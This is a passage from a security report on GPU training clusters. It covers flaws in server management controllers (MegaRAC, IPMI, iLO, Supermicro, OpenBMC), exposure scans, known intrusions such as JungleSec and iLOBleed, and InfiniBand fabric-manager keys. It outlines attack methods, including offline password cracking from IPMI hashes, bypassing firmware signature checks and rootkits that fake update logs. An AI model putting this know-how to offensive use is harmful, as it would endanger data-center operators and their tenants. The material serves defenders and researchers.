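The XD670 is the most relevant server here, and HPE describes it as a machine for training large AI models, with eight NVIDIA H100 or H200 GPUs and up to four terabytes of host memory. Its BMC has the usual remote console and virtual media.

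Eclypsium created a new administrator account through Redfish without logging in, on version 1.17, the latest at the time. The account also worked for the BMC's web pages and all its remote functions. Eclypsium lists version 1.17 as tested only in the emulator, so the published demonstration of a full takeover probably took place there. The tests on physical machines confirmed the flaw in older versions.

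Other makers were affected too. SecurityWeek adds Lenovo to the confirmed list, and The Stack also names Gigabyte, NetApp, Siemens and Blackcore.

The severity score depends on who can reach the BMC. Under CVSS version 3, Eclypsium scores the flaw 10.0 if Redfish is open to the internet and 9.6 if an attacker first needs a foothold on an adjacent network. Under version 4, the scores are 10.0 and 9.4. The lower scores apply to a well-run GPU cluster, whose BMCs sit on an internal management network. They are lower only because the attacker needs that foothold first, and the damage afterwards is the same.

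In March 2025, Eclypsium found about 1,000 MegaRAC systems exposed to the internet using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* put the number at 4,110 that July, based on security certificates that AMI appears to have issued. The two companies used different methods, so the higher figure doesn't show that exposure grew. Censys couldn't tell which firmware versions the devices ran, and some had presumably been patched. Neither figure includes the much larger number of BMCs on internal networks.

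Eclypsium's descriptions of what could follow are more speculative. An attacker on one BMC could use its Linux system to attack others on the same management network, or order them all to restart repeatedly while locking administrators out. Administrators might mistake this for a hardware fault. Removing altered firmware from a BMC can require special tools or even soldering. Eclypsium also cites two outside researchers who destroyed a pair of Intel Xeon processors by using modified BMC firmware to raise their voltage. These steps seem plausible, but Eclypsium doesn't report trying them across a whole data center.

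### From AMI to the operator

Many server makers ship MegaRAC, so one flaw in it can affect customers of all of them. In 2022, Eclypsium listed 17 companies known to have used MegaRAC, including Dell, HPE, Lenovo and NVIDIA, and it says the 2025 flaw affects more than a dozen manufacturers. Cloud companies buy large numbers of identical servers because they are easier to run and replace, so a single vulnerable version may be on thousands of machines in one data center.

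A company on such a list isn't necessarily affected by a particular flaw, because makers use different versions and switch on different features. After the 2022 disclosure, the Chinese maker Inspur confirmed that its products were safe, while NVIDIA confirmed that its products were affected and planned an update for May 2023, five months after the flaws became public.

The fix has to pass through the same chain. AMI corrects its code and sends it to the server makers. Each maker merges the correction into its own firmware, tests it on each model and publishes an update. Only then can an operator install it, and the flaw is public in the meantime. Eclypsium notes that installing the update means taking equipment out of service. In a GPU cluster, the operator may have to interrupt a training run or wait for it to finish.

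AMI disclosed the 2025 flaw and released patches for it on the same day. According to MITRE, AMI had reserved the CVE number on 28 November 2024, so it had probably known about the problem for more than three months by then.

The server makers took longer, and accounts of the dates differ. *Vendors Slowly Patch Critical MegaRAC Flaw*, a Slashdot post by itwbennett that quotes Network World, gives 20 March for HPE's XD670 update and 17 April for Lenovo's. Updates for four Asus motherboards appeared even later, although the files were dated March. But The Hacker News reported around the time of the disclosure that HPE and Lenovo had already released updates. The companies may have published advisories before the firmware was ready.

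Gigabyte announced fixed firmware in *AMI MegaRAC SPx Redfish Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) on 25 April, more than six weeks after AMI's patch. It lists four fixed versions, depending on the BMC chip and the type of board. AMI's own fixed versions are 12.7 and 13.5, and HPE uses yet another numbering scheme. An operator with servers from several makers therefore has to look up the safe version for each model.

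A maker can take weeks just to find out which of its products are affected. NetApp (2025), which sells storage systems, published its first notice on 28 March and revised it six times. It added a group of storage appliances to the affected list on 4 April, then removed half of them on 23 April because their firmware did not have the flaw. On 15 May it announced that it would not fix the BMCs in two other product groups. It released the fix for the remaining appliances on 30 July, 141 days after AMI's patch. Until then, NetApp advised customers to unplug the BMC's network port or restrict who could reach it.

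heise online's *Attacks on remote maintenance weak points in servers from HPE, Lenovo* concluded that some administrators had evidently not installed the updates by late June. It added that factory settings may turn on remote management and make it available through the ordinary network ports, which administrators can easily overlook. Eclypsium warns that even new servers almost always arrive with old firmware.

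A tenant that rents an XD670 to train a model can patch the operating system the same day a flaw becomes public. However, it normally has to wait for the operator to update the BMC, and it may have no way to check whether the operator has done so.

### The US catalogue of exploited flaws

When Eclypsium disclosed the flaw in March 2025, it knew of no attacks that used it. On 25 June, the US agency CISA (2025) added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog, citing evidence of active exploitation. In an assessment from the day before, included in MITRE's record, CISA said that attackers could automate the attack and rated its technical impact as total. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, it was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue.

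CISA published no details about the attacks, including who carried them out, how many servers they reached, or whether any of those servers had GPUs.

The listing came with a deadline of 16 July 2025, according to NIST, which runs the US vulnerability database. By then, federal civilian agencies had to apply the maker's fix or other protections, or stop using the product. An agency with the NetApp appliances that got their update on 30 July could not have met the deadline by patching, and would have had to cut off access to the BMCs instead. The order doesn't bind private companies, so a neocloud with unpatched XD670s had no deadline under it, although CISA urges companies to act on it too.

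## Do other vendors' BMCs have similar flaws, and how many are exposed?

Researchers have found serious flaws in BMC firmware from most of the large server makers, not just in AMI's. Some of the oldest flaws come from the IPMI standard, so every product that follows it has them. In the largest study so far, which Moore presented in August 2026, about 23% of the management devices that runZero found on the internet looked open to an attacker who had no password. In a sample from inside company networks, the figure was 29%. It is much harder to say how many of these devices belong to GPU clusters.

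### The IPMI weaknesses of 2013

In 2013, the security researcher Dan Farmer showed that IPMI is poor at checking who sends it commands. The security company Rapid7 worked with Moore on tools to test for the problems and documented them (Rapid7, 2013). The US government issued an alert that July.

Two of the problems are settings that administrators can switch off. IPMI lets the caller choose from a numbered list of cipher suites, which are sets of security algorithms. Suite 0 turns authentication off, so anyone with a valid username can get into a BMC that accepts it. Some BMCs also accept a login with an empty username. Most administrators seem to have switched both settings off. In 2026, Moore found 697 devices on the internet that completed a session under suite 0 and 7,614 that accepted an empty username.

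The password leak that NVIDIA's researchers used against AMI's firmware is harder to fix, because it is part of the login that IPMI 2.0 prescribes. In outline, the login goes like this:

1. The caller and the BMC agree on which algorithms to use.
2. The caller sends a username and a random number.
3. The BMC replies with a random number of its own and a code, which it computes from the account's password and the values exchanged so far.
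4. The caller sends back a similar code to prove that it knows the password too.

The code in step 3 lets an administrator confirm that the machine at the other end is the real BMC, but the BMC has to send it before the caller has proved anything. An attacker can stop there and test password guesses on their own computers until one produces the same code, since they already have every other value that went into it. These guesses never reach the BMC, so it has no failed logins to record and no reason to lock the account. Some products reply only for usernames that exist, but this gives little protection when the username is easy to guess, such as "ADMIN" or "root".

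A vendor can't remove the code without departing from the standard. The standard added support for a stronger hash function, SHA-256, but an attacker can still test password guesses against the result. In *In Which I Savagely Impugn the Honor and Monoculture of IPMI*, Farmer rejected the idea that this solved the problem and judged IPMI about as bad as it had been more than six years earlier. A long, random password does help. IPMI 2.0 allows up to 20 characters, and nobody could feasibly guess a random password of that length.

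The same design affects how a BMC stores passwords. Most systems keep only a one-way hash, but a BMC needs the password itself to compute the code in step 3. Vendors therefore encrypt the passwords and must store the key as well. According to Moore, Lenovo uses a separate key for each server and protects it with a security chip. OpenBMC keeps the key material beside the encrypted passwords. Supermicro builds one key into the firmware for all its BMCs, so anyone with the public firmware file can decrypt a password database exported from any of them.

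### How runZero audited the firmware

Most BMC research since 2013 has looked at one vendor at a time, and runZero argues that few researchers had gone back to the IPMI code. Moore's team collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors. For 33 of those vendors, the team could unpack a complete file system with standard tools and no secret keys. It then decompiled the programs and had language models look for mistakes in the code.

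The models processed 38 billion tokens (fragments of words) in about a month. The team used half of them to measure how common the flaws were and only 6% to develop exploits. It also gave the same code to several models and compared their answers, which caught problems that a single model could miss. In one test, eight models examined a module of HPE's iLO 4 in which the team was tracking 12 problems. Six of the problems appeared in all eight models' answers, but two others each appeared in only one.

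The team treated each model report as a lead, and most leads turned out to be wrong. It tried to disprove each one, then tested the rest in emulators and on nine physical servers from two vendors. It confirmed 123 findings, of which it rated 9 critical and 14 high. It also had 396 write-ups of failed experiments.

The 123 findings cover 31 vendors. Dell and H3C have 12 each, Huawei and Supermicro 9 each, HPE 8 and ASRock Rack 5. The list also includes 11 from Lantronix and 9 from Eaton, which make remote console and power equipment, so not all of the findings are BMC flaws. Some of the findings weren't new. *CVE-2024-38508, an N-day story* (todb, 2026) describes a flaw in Lenovo's BMC firmware that gives an attacker full rights and already had a 2024 CVE identifier.

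Most of the findings require a valid login, but four chains of flaws, on three vendors' firmware, give an attacker an administrator session without one. From there, the team tried to get full control of the BMC, then to change its firmware, and finally to run code on the host. Moore reports that chained bugs often gave full control of the BMC, but that changing the firmware was difficult and running code on the host was harder.

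runZero sells software that finds devices like these, so it benefits from alarming results. The details it is still withholding also limit how far outsiders can check its work. But it has drafted 35 advisories for eight vendors, and vendors will be able to confirm or dispute those. Kerner (2026), in *Out of band, out of mind*, described the flaws as largely unpatched that August.

### Mistakes that several vendors made

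The most striking flaws are in the IPMI login. Its steps should happen in a fixed order, because each one records something that the next one checks. Some firmware accepts a later step after an earlier one was skipped, and then checks the caller against empty or leftover values instead of a real password. Other firmware lets a caller attach an already open session to a different account. A well-designed BMC tracks which step comes next, refuses any other, and wipes the record when the session ends.

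Another group of flaws lets a sender turn off the security checks on its own messages. At login, the caller and the BMC normally agree to sign and encrypt all later messages, each of which carries markers showing whether it is signed and encrypted. Moore found that firmware from three vendors checks only the markers and ignores the agreement. If a message is marked as unprotected, the BMC skips the security checks and runs the command with the rights of whoever opened the session.

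To exploit this, an attacker needs the session's identification number, which is sent unencrypted in every message. The three vendors' firmware doesn't check whether a message comes from the same address as the original login. On two of them, the attacker would have to watch the traffic to get the number. On the third, the numbers increase by a fixed step, so an attacker who can't see the traffic could guess one. Monitoring software that regularly polls BMCs for temperatures would give an attacker many open sessions to target.

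CERT Coordination Center's *BMC software fails to validate IPMI session* (2024) had warned of a similar flaw two years earlier. Attackers could hijack sessions on several makers' BMCs because the firmware didn't protect the sessions' integrity. A defender can test for this flaw by sending an unprotected message in a session that should be protected and checking whether the BMC rejects it.

Vendors also keep building shared secrets into their firmware. A key inside a firmware file is the same on every device that runs that firmware, and anyone who downloads the file can extract it. In 2013, Rapid7 found such keys in Supermicro's firmware for both the web server and remote login. In 2026, Moore counted 13,669 devices on the internet using a private key found in published firmware. In one Huawei product, a built-in key for a monitoring protocol gives full administrator rights and still works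 after the administrator changes the password.

The audit also found more familiar programming errors. On a physical HPE iLO 4, the team retrieved the factory password over the network without logging in. It got in because very large values bypassed a length check in the remote login service. The BMC function that reads the password checks how much data a program requests, but not whether the program is authorized to read it.

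Operators can avoid many of these flaws by turning IPMI off, the first defence on Moore's list. But the newer web interfaces also have flaws. Moore lists five in which they pass unsafe text into a command or a database query, including one that an attacker can exploit without logging in. runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities* describes a 2026 flaw, with a severity score of 9.8, that let anyone who could reach Cisco's BMC over the network change any user's password, including an administrator's.

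### Supermicro's signature checks

A signature check on firmware updates is usually the last protection against someone with an administrator account on a BMC gaining lasting control of it. Researchers have bypassed this check on Supermicro's BMCs, and then bypassed the fix.

The maker's signature covers only the regions of the firmware image that are listed in a table inside the image. When an administrator uploads an update, the BMC reads the table, computes a hash of the listed regions and checks it against the signature.

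In January 2025, Supermicro patched CVE-2024-10237, a flaw in how its BMCs checked firmware updates, which NVIDIA's researchers had reported. The BMC used a table in the update file to find the signed contents, but didn't verify the table itself. An attacker could modify the firmware, put an untouched copy of the signed contents elsewhere in the file, and point the table to that copy. The check then passed, and the BMC installed the attacker's version.

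Supermicro's fix restricted what the table could contain. Binarly, a firmware security company, reported in September 2025 that the fix was incomplete. An attacker could add a fake table in a part of the image that the signature didn't cover, and the BMC would use that one instead (CVE-2025-7937). Binarly found the same mistake in a different kind of table that other Supermicro firmware uses (CVE-2025-6198).

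The fix blocked one way of abusing the table, but the BMC still relied on unsigned data to determine what to check. A safer design would put the list of regions in the signed part of the image or hard-code it in the software that does the checking. All three flaws have moderate severity scores because exploiting them requires administrator access to the BMC. An attacker with that access can install altered firmware that remains after someone reinstalls the host's operating system or replaces its disks.

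Moore found weak checks elsewhere too. One vendor's BMC verifies updates with a public key stored in a file that an attacker can replace. Another flaw, CVE-2026-65221, lets an attacker bypass the firmware check. The BMC accepts unsigned backups of its settings, and an attacker can use one to add a file that the BMC runs every time it starts. The team showed that this worked on about four generations of the product, and resetting the BMC doesn't remove the file.

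### OpenBMC

Flaws in OpenBMC matter more each year because more vendors build on it. According to Moore, the largest cloud companies also use it on machines they design themselves.

Vulners' *OSV:CVE 2021 39296* records a flaw in OpenBMC 2.9 that let an attacker bypass authentication with specially made IPMI messages and take full control of the system. Google's security researchers found it in 2021, and it has the maximum severity score of 10.

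On 15 September 2026, Moore's company, runZero, disclosed new critical flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI code. Some let an attacker bypass the login, and others let a user with few rights gain more. In one flaw, the login check can use a default key left in the software instead of the user's password. Another lets a caller switch an open session to a different account.

BMCs also have flaws outside IPMI. IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-7868* warns that OpenBMC users with read-only accounts could make themselves administrators through the web interface. The flaw affects some of IBM's Power servers and has a moderate severity score of 6.5, since an attacker must already have an account.

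For GPU clusters, the most relevant product in the audit is probably NVIDIA's BlueField-3, since operators rely on DPUs like it to restrict what tenants can do. Moore lists it among the products on which the team tried to chain flaws together. The full chain didn't necessarily work, and a product that uses OpenBMC may not have its network IPMI service turned on. Hyperscalers in particular have the engineers to remove parts they don't need.

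One clear advantage of shared open-source code over AMI's model is that everyone can see a fix as soon as the project publishes it. But the fix still has to reach servers through each vendor, as AMI's fixes do, and attackers can read it in the meantime.

### What Moore's scan counted

runZero also measured how many devices had these flaws. For the internet, it combined results from Shodan with IPMI probes across the whole range of ordinary (IPv4) internet addresses. For internal networks, it used anonymised data from its own customers. Moore's Black Hat slides contain two slightly different sets of totals. The table uses the one with 125,430 internet devices, because the before-and-after comparison is based on it.

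| | Public internet | Inside company networks |
|---|---|---|
| Management devices of all kinds | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| BMCs | 82,455 | 130,430 |
| Devices that answer IPMI | 50,945 | 72,996 |
| Devices that give out a password-derived code | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |
| Open without a credential, by flaws already known | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| Open without a credential, with the new findings included | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |

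The last row shows a large increase because Moore's team knew more ways into the same devices, not because administrators became more careless. The figures for open devices exclude those whose passwords an attacker could crack from the leaked code.

Moore's DEF CON talk, days later, gave different percentages, which rose from 8% to 21% on the internet and from 12% to 30% on internal networks. These start higher mostly because they include devices with default or weak passwords. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reported 86,000 exposed BMCs and 120,000 internal devices, which matches neither set of totals in the slides.

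In the second set of totals, 27,796 of the 126,151 devices on the internet (22%) are classed as decoys, set up to attract and study attackers. The scanner recorded the decoys but didn't test them, so they count towards the total but not towards the vulnerable devices. Excluding them would raise the vulnerable share on the internet from 23% to about 29%, almost the same as on internal networks.

The internal sample comes from organisations that use runZero's products, which may not represent other companies. They care enough about security to pay for an inventory of their devices, but they may also have larger and older networks than most. Moore also warns of survivor bias on the internet, where the easiest targets may no longer be visible.

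The internal figures may still matter more for a cluster, because an attacker who has access to its management network sees roughly what runZero's customers see.

Few operators put a BMC on the internet on purpose, but Kerner describes how it can happen by accident. If a BMC that shares a network port with the host loses its settings, it may request a new address on whatever network the cable is plugged into, which can be a public one.

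### Lava's count

Lava, another security company, published its own count of exposed BMCs in July 2026. Its scan on 6 May found 36,872 internet addresses that answered IPMI, and 24,650 of those gave out a password-derived code before login. Reporting on this scan, Plumb (2026) wrote of more than 36,000 vulnerable controllers in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management*, while The Hacker News used the lower figure in its headline, *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026).

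Moore counted 23,288 leaking devices, close to Lava's count. Their IPMI totals differ more, at 50,945 for Moore and 36,872 for Lava, probably because Lava relied on Shodan while Moore also sent probes across the internet. The number of leaks also depends on which usernames each team tried, because some BMCs reply only to valid ones. The figure of roughly 24,000 leaking devices is the most reliable of these because two independent teams arrived at it.

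The number of exposed BMCs has probably fallen since 2013, but the earlier and later counts used methods too different to show by how much. Moore recalls that academic researchers counted about 100,000 exposed BMCs in 2013.

BTW Media points out that Lava counted addresses, not servers or companies, and that an attacker with a leaked code still has to find the password, log in and use the access. Lava did match weak passwords to 6,240 addresses that accepted an empty username, and common passwords to 2,340 with a named account such as "root".

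Factory passwords are a larger concern because many look stronger than they are. Supermicro used to ship every BMC with the same password, but since late 2019 it has printed a unique one on each server. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that these passwords have a fixed length and contain only capital letters, which leaves about 141 trillion possibilities. Lava estimates that eight GPUs could try them all in about an hour. HPE's factory passwords are shorter, and a lab server with eight GPUs needed only 32 seconds.

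Moore found 694 HPE servers in use with their factory passwords, nearly all of them older models. Among BMCs with an administrator account that leaked a code, 8.6% of those running iLO 4 still had the factory password, compared with one of 4,185 running iLO 5 and none of 2,342 running iLO 6. However, Moore's team searched only passwords made up entirely of digits, and it cautions that the zero for newer models reflects passwords that nobody had tried. Lava's test, which took 32 seconds for HPE, suggests that trying them would be quick.

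Supermicro told Lava that the attack was plausible and that it would review its password policy for future hardware. It also repeated its advice to change the factory password during setup. HPE sent only an automated acknowledgement, according to Techzine.

### How much this says about GPU clusters

The most direct evidence comes from Lava, which tested two neighbouring addresses at an American company that rents out bare-metal GPU servers and whose published policy allows such tests. Both addresses belonged to recent Supermicro boards, and Lava recovered the factory password of each. It didn't log in, and the company closed the exposure after Lava reported it. This shows that a GPU provider can leave its BMCs on the internet with their factory passwords unchanged, but two boards at one company can't show how common that is.

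Kerner adds that some devices in Moore's research have a million dollars' worth of GPU hardware behind a web login with no password, but doesn't say how many. Moore's scan couldn't have produced a reliable count, because a BMC doesn't usually show what kind of server it manages. The team could match only 2,758 of 87,735 exposed BMCs with their hosts.

The averages are a poor guide to any particular GPU cluster. They come from thousands of networks with equipment of every age, including many HPE server models too old for modern AI training. The servers in a GPU cluster are mostly identical, so even if 29% of BMCs are open across many companies, nearly all of them may be open in one cluster and none in another.

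## Have attackers used BMCs in real intrusions?

Since at least 2018, attackers have broken into servers through their BMCs to encrypt files, wipe disks and post ransom demands. The short public record consists mainly of one ransomware campaign, one piece of malware in HPE's firmware, a few dozen ransom notes on login pages, and a US government listing without details. No public report seems to describe an intruder using a BMC to enter a GPU cluster or steal model weights.

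### JungleSec, 2018

In November 2018, ransomware called JungleSec began infecting servers through poorly secured IPMI. The news site BleepingComputer spoke to two victims, and *Hackers infect Linux servers with JungleSec Ransomware via IPMI Remote console* (Paganini, 2018) summarised its reporting. One victim still had the manufacturer's default password on the BMC. The other had disabled the administrator account and suspected that the attacker had used a vulnerability.

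The attackers then did much the same as NVIDIA's researchers later did on their own test server. They restarted the host in single-user mode, a Linux repair mode that can give full rights without a password. They downloaded an ordinary encryption program, compiled it on the server and ran it on the victim's files. They left a note demanding 0.3 bitcoin, and many victims reportedly paid and got no reply.

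None of this required altered firmware. A bootloader password, one of the recommended defences, would have kept the attackers out of single-user mode even after they had control of the BMC.

The evidence for how the attackers got in comes from what the two victims told a journalist, and neither victim seems to have published an examination of the BMC. The explanation for the first case, a default password, is easy to believe. The second case is less clear, and it may not have involved a new vulnerability, since some BMCs accept a login with an empty username.

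Earlier in the same year as JungleSec, an Iranian researcher, M Shahpasandi, posted a screenshot of an HPE server with a notice demanding two bitcoin for a decryption tool. iTnews' *HPE servers targeted by ransomware criminals* attributed the attack to password guessing over IPMI, and added that other researchers had seen people scanning the whole internet for iLO 4, the BMC on that server. iTnews found 5,040 exposed iLO 4 controllers.

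### iLOBleed, 2021

On 28 December 2021, the Tehran security company Amnpardaz reported finding malware, which it named iLOBleed, in the firmware of HPE's iLO 4. The company believed this was the first report of real-world malware in iLO firmware, according to Security Affairs' *New iLOBleed Rootkit, the first time ever that malware targets iLO firmware*. The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* reports that Amnpardaz had investigated several incidents at Iranian organisations since 2020.

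iLOBleed is a rootkit, which means malware that keeps full control of a machine while hiding its own presence. From Amnpardaz's findings, an infection went roughly like this:

1. The attacker installed altered iLO firmware, with the malware disguised as one of its normal modules.
2. The module wiped the host's disks.
3. The administrator reinstalled the operating system. The malware survived, because it sat in the BMC's own flash.
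4. After an interval, the module wiped the disks again.

iLOBleed silently blocked firmware updates while displaying the usual progress messages and writing the usual log entries. According to SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers*, it also took the correct version number from the new firmware and showed it in the web console. An administrator who tried to update suspect firmware would therefore see an up-to-date BMC while the infected firmware kept running.

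iLOBleed changed the displayed firmware version number but not the login page, which HPE had redesigned between versions. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* reproduces a screenshot of an infected BMC that reports version 2.55 but has the login page of version 2.30. Amnpardaz told administrators to look for this mismatch, and warned that the attackers could correct it.

Nobody has established how the attackers first got in. They may have exploited old iLO flaws over the network, or taken over the host and infected the BMC from there. Amnpardaz pointed out that infecting the BMC from the host works even with the iLO network cable unplugged.

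HPE (2022) responded that the vulnerability, CVE-2017-12542, affected only iLO 4 and that it had released a fix in 2017. It told customers to install that fix. Moore calls the vulnerability the most exploited of all iLO bugs.

That advice was incomplete, as someone from Amnpardaz explained in *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a thread on HPE's support forum. The update would only appear to work on an infected server. An attacker could also reinstall the old firmware on a clean server, exploit the flaw, and then restore the new version to hide the attack. The next generation, iLO 5, had a setting to prevent such downgrades, but it was off by default. The poster also claimed that the attacks had affected firmware on fully patched servers of other generations, although Amnpardaz had found iLOBleed itself only in iLO 4.

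According to the same post, administrators had no way to check the firmware at the time. Amnpardaz released an open-source scanner later that month.

Most of what is known about iLOBleed comes from this one company, which didn't name any victims. But HPE accepted that the malware existed, and other researchers could check the screenshots and scanner.

### Ransom notes on login pages

After Amnpardaz's report, Eclypsium searched Shodan for HPE BMCs on the internet and found 7,799. Of these, 44 showed obvious signs of ransomware on their login pages.

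Lava found more of these notes in the scan it published in July 2026. Help Net Security describes one in the security notice panel of an iLO 4 login page. In it, the attacker claimed that the server's data was encrypted, demanded 0.3 bitcoin and gave a disposable email address for contact. The security vendor Secure.com adds in *24,000 Data Center Servers Sit Wide Open* (2026) that a major car parts maker had several exposed servers with ransom notes.

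The ransom notes show only that someone was able to change what the BMC displays, though Secure.com treats them as proof that ransomware crews are inside these systems. Help Net Security points out that nobody has confirmed that the attacker encrypted anything on the server whose BMC displayed the 0.3 bitcoin demand. An attacker could post a note on many login pages and hope that some owners pay without checking.

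The notes may also be old. Similar ones were already appearing on iLO 4 in 2018, and it isn't clear from the coverage of Lava's scan when anyone posted the ones it found. The owner of a BMC that still publicly shows a ransom note probably rarely looks at it, so the note could have been there for years.

### What the 2025 listing establishes

CISA's June 2025 listing of the AMI MegaRAC login bypass is the strongest official evidence that attackers use BMC flaws, because it shows that the US government had evidence of someone exploiting this one. NIST's entry for the flaw includes the listing but no attacker, victim or method. The entry's references are press articles and company pages about the flaw, and none seems to be an incident report.

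Eclypsium suggested that the most likely culprits were espionage groups working for the Chinese government. It named five, all with a history of exploiting firmware or keeping long-term access to valuable targets (Goodin, 2025, *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets*). This is a guess based on the groups' past behavior, since nobody has published any traces of these attacks.

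The attackers didn't need to be that capable, because Goodin notes that Eclypsium's March disclosure included working demonstration code. By June, anyone could have tried it on any BMC they could reach. The listing is equally consistent with a careful government intrusion and with an amateur running the published code against random addresses.

No further details seem to have come out since. In August 2026, more than a year later, Moore still cited the listing itself as evidence of exploitation and did not point to a specific incident.

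### Are these attacks rare, or rarely seen?

The list may be short because attackers seldom use BMCs, or because they do and nobody notices.

The best evidence that such attacks are rare comes from ransomware. A ransomware crew has to reveal itself to get paid, so its victims know they were attacked even if they have no security software on the BMC. Tens of thousands of BMCs have been on the internet for more than a decade, many with weak passwords. If criminals were exploiting them on a large scale, we would expect to see far more than the handful of victims on record and the 44 login pages that Eclypsium counted.

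Attackers also usually have easier options. A stolen password or an unpatched program on the host often gives them what they want without having to learn how a particular vendor's BMC works. Altering BMC firmware is hard, as Moore's team found. Using the console, as JungleSec did, is much easier, but it requires restarting the server, which the owner may notice.

Cloudflare, which runs a global network of servers, checked its BMC logs for malicious activity and found none. It records logins, power changes and firmware updates by default. This is useful evidence, but a company that keeps such detailed logs is probably a harder target than most. A clean log is also less reassuring if the BMC itself wrote it, because iLOBleed wrote false entries in the BMC's log.

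Some attacks on BMCs may have gone undetected because companies usually detect intruders with a program, called an agent, that watches the host's operating system. In a blog post that Plumb quotes, Michael Katchinskiy, Lava's head of security research, wrote that most security tools monitor the operating system and its workloads, but largely not the BMC. The Record reported in 2021 that very few products could detect malware at iLO's level.

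An attacker who cracks a leaked IPMI password also leaves little for anyone to find, since the only login looks like an administrator's.

iLOBleed is probably the best example of how long an attack can stay hidden. The malware was in use from 2020, but Amnpardaz didn't publish its findings until the end of 2021, and by the time it discovered the malware the attackers had started wiping disks. Amnpardaz thought that using such an expensive tool to destroy data was a blatant mistake, because it made discovery more likely. If the attackers had only copied data, the infected servers would have kept working and their administrators would have had little reason to examine the BMC.

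According to Eclypsium, the espionage group PLATINUM sent commands to its malware through Intel's AMT, an out-of-band management system found in many business PCs, because the host's firewall couldn't monitor that traffic. AMT isn't a BMC, but both appeal to intruders for this reason.

Other evidence for hidden attacks is weaker. In 2023, Eclypsium wrote that attackers who target data centers often go after remote management interfaces and their passwords, but this is a general claim. Eclypsium, Lava and runZero also all gain customers if people believe that hidden attacks are common.

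The survivor bias Moore describes could also be hiding attacks. Excluding decoys, about 2.5% of internet-facing devices are vulnerable to known flaws, compared with 8.3% of those on internal networks. Attackers may have wrecked the missing vulnerable devices, but owners may just as well have fixed them or taken them offline. The two groups also contain different products, so the comparison can't show how many attacks took place.

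Both explanations are probably right, but for different kinds of attack. Ransomware and disk wiping through BMCs do seem to be uncommon, since victims would notice them. But in nearly every case documented in any detail, people learned of the attack because the attacker destroyed something or left a message, so the record contains very little information about quiet theft.

### GPU clusters and model weights

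The closest known case to an attack on a GPU cluster is Lava's permitted test at an American GPU rental company, which stopped before login. Kerner reported GPU hardware exposed behind a login page with no password, but did not describe a break-in.

The attacks behind CISA's listing could have involved GPU servers such as HPE's XD670, but no victims have been named, so it is impossible to tell.

The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Someone stealing model weights would want the server to keep running normally and would have no reason to reveal the theft. The developer would still have its own copy of the weights, so nothing would appear to be missing. If the attack restarted a server, operators could mistake the restart for an ordinary failure. A developer that discovered the theft might also prefer not to disclose it.

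It is also quite possible that no one has stolen weights this way. Someone who wants them might find it easier to steal an employee's password or bribe an insider than to attack a BMC on a closed management network.

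## What does control of a fabric manager grant?

Someone who controls a fabric manager can map the whole cluster, cut off any machine in it, and let different tenants' machines exchange traffic. They can't use the fabric manager to log in to a host, restart it or read its disks. It is less clear whether they can read another machine's memory, because remote memory access also needs keys that the fabric manager doesn't issue.

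### How an InfiniBand subnet manager works

The switches and network adapters on an InfiniBand fabric start up without addresses or routes. The subnet manager supplies both. NVIDIA describes a process that goes roughly like this:

1. If the fabric has several subnet managers, they find each other, and the one with the highest priority setting takes charge. The others stand by in case it fails.
2. The subnet manager sends queries through the fabric. Each device replies with its type (switch or adapter) and its GUID, a 64-bit hardware identifier.
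3. It assigns each device a local address.
4. It computes routes between the devices.
5. It writes a forwarding table into each switch, listing which port leads to which address.
6. It writes partition keys into the adapters and, if the operator has turned this on, into the switch ports next to them.
7. It repeats the search regularly to pick up restarts and changed cables. Devices also send it alerts.

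The routes must be chosen carefully because an InfiniBand switch sends a packet only when the next switch has room for it. Packets wait instead of getting lost, so badly chosen routes can leave a ring of switches waiting for each other forever. *Leveraging InfiniBand Controller to Configure Deadlock-Free Routing Engines for Dragonflies* (2025) addresses how to avoid such deadlocks in one type of large network.

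The subnet manager does all of this with management packets, which travel over the same cables as the tenants' data but in a separate lane. Oracle, which rents out GB200 servers on InfiniBand, contrasts this with its Ethernet clusters, where the control systems sit outside the fabric. According to Oracle, InfiniBand was designed for fabrics where everyone belongs to one trusted organisation. A bare-metal tenant controls an adapter on the fabric, so without further protection it could send its own management packets.

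### What each key protects

InfiniBand's protection relies on keys. A key is a number that the sender puts in a packet and the receiver compares with a stored copy. Keys work like passwords, and NVIDIA notes that they don't encrypt data.

| Key | What checks it | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Partition key (P_Key) | Adapters and, optionally, switches | Which endpoints may exchange traffic |
| Management key (M_Key) | Adapters and switches | Device settings, including addresses, forwarding tables and partitions |
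| Subnet manager key (SM_Key) | Subnet managers | The handover of control from one subnet manager to another |
| Subnet administration key (SA_Key) | The subnet manager's directory service | Sensitive records about the fabric |
| Congestion control key (CC_Key) | Adapters and switches | Settings that slow senders down when the network is busy |
| Aggregation management key (AM_Key) | Adapters and switches that take part | In-network aggregation, in which switches combine results from many machines |

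The M_Key is probably the most important key, because someone who can change a device's settings can also change its partitions. The operator sets a protection level that determines how well the M_Key protects a device against snooping. At level 0, a device returns its M_Key to anyone who queries it. At level 1, it withholds the key but still answers other queries, and at level 2 it answers nothing without the right key. NVIDIA's UFM manual describes an option that gives every port its own M_Key and automatically raises level 0 to level 2.

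M_Key protection can also lapse by design, so that devices remain manageable if a subnet manager fails permanently and nobody else has its keys. A device that receives a wrong M_Key alerts the subnet manager and waits, for 60 seconds by default. If it gets no response, it stops enforcing the key, and a new subnet manager can take over. An attacker who can silence the real subnet manager during the wait could try to exploit this. An operator can make the wait infinite, but not while using separate keys for each port, because the software then resets it to 60 seconds.

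These keys keep out impostors, but they do not protect against someone who already controls the subnet manager. The subnet manager generates the M_Keys and several of the other keys and stores them in files, so an intruder with full access to its server can read them.

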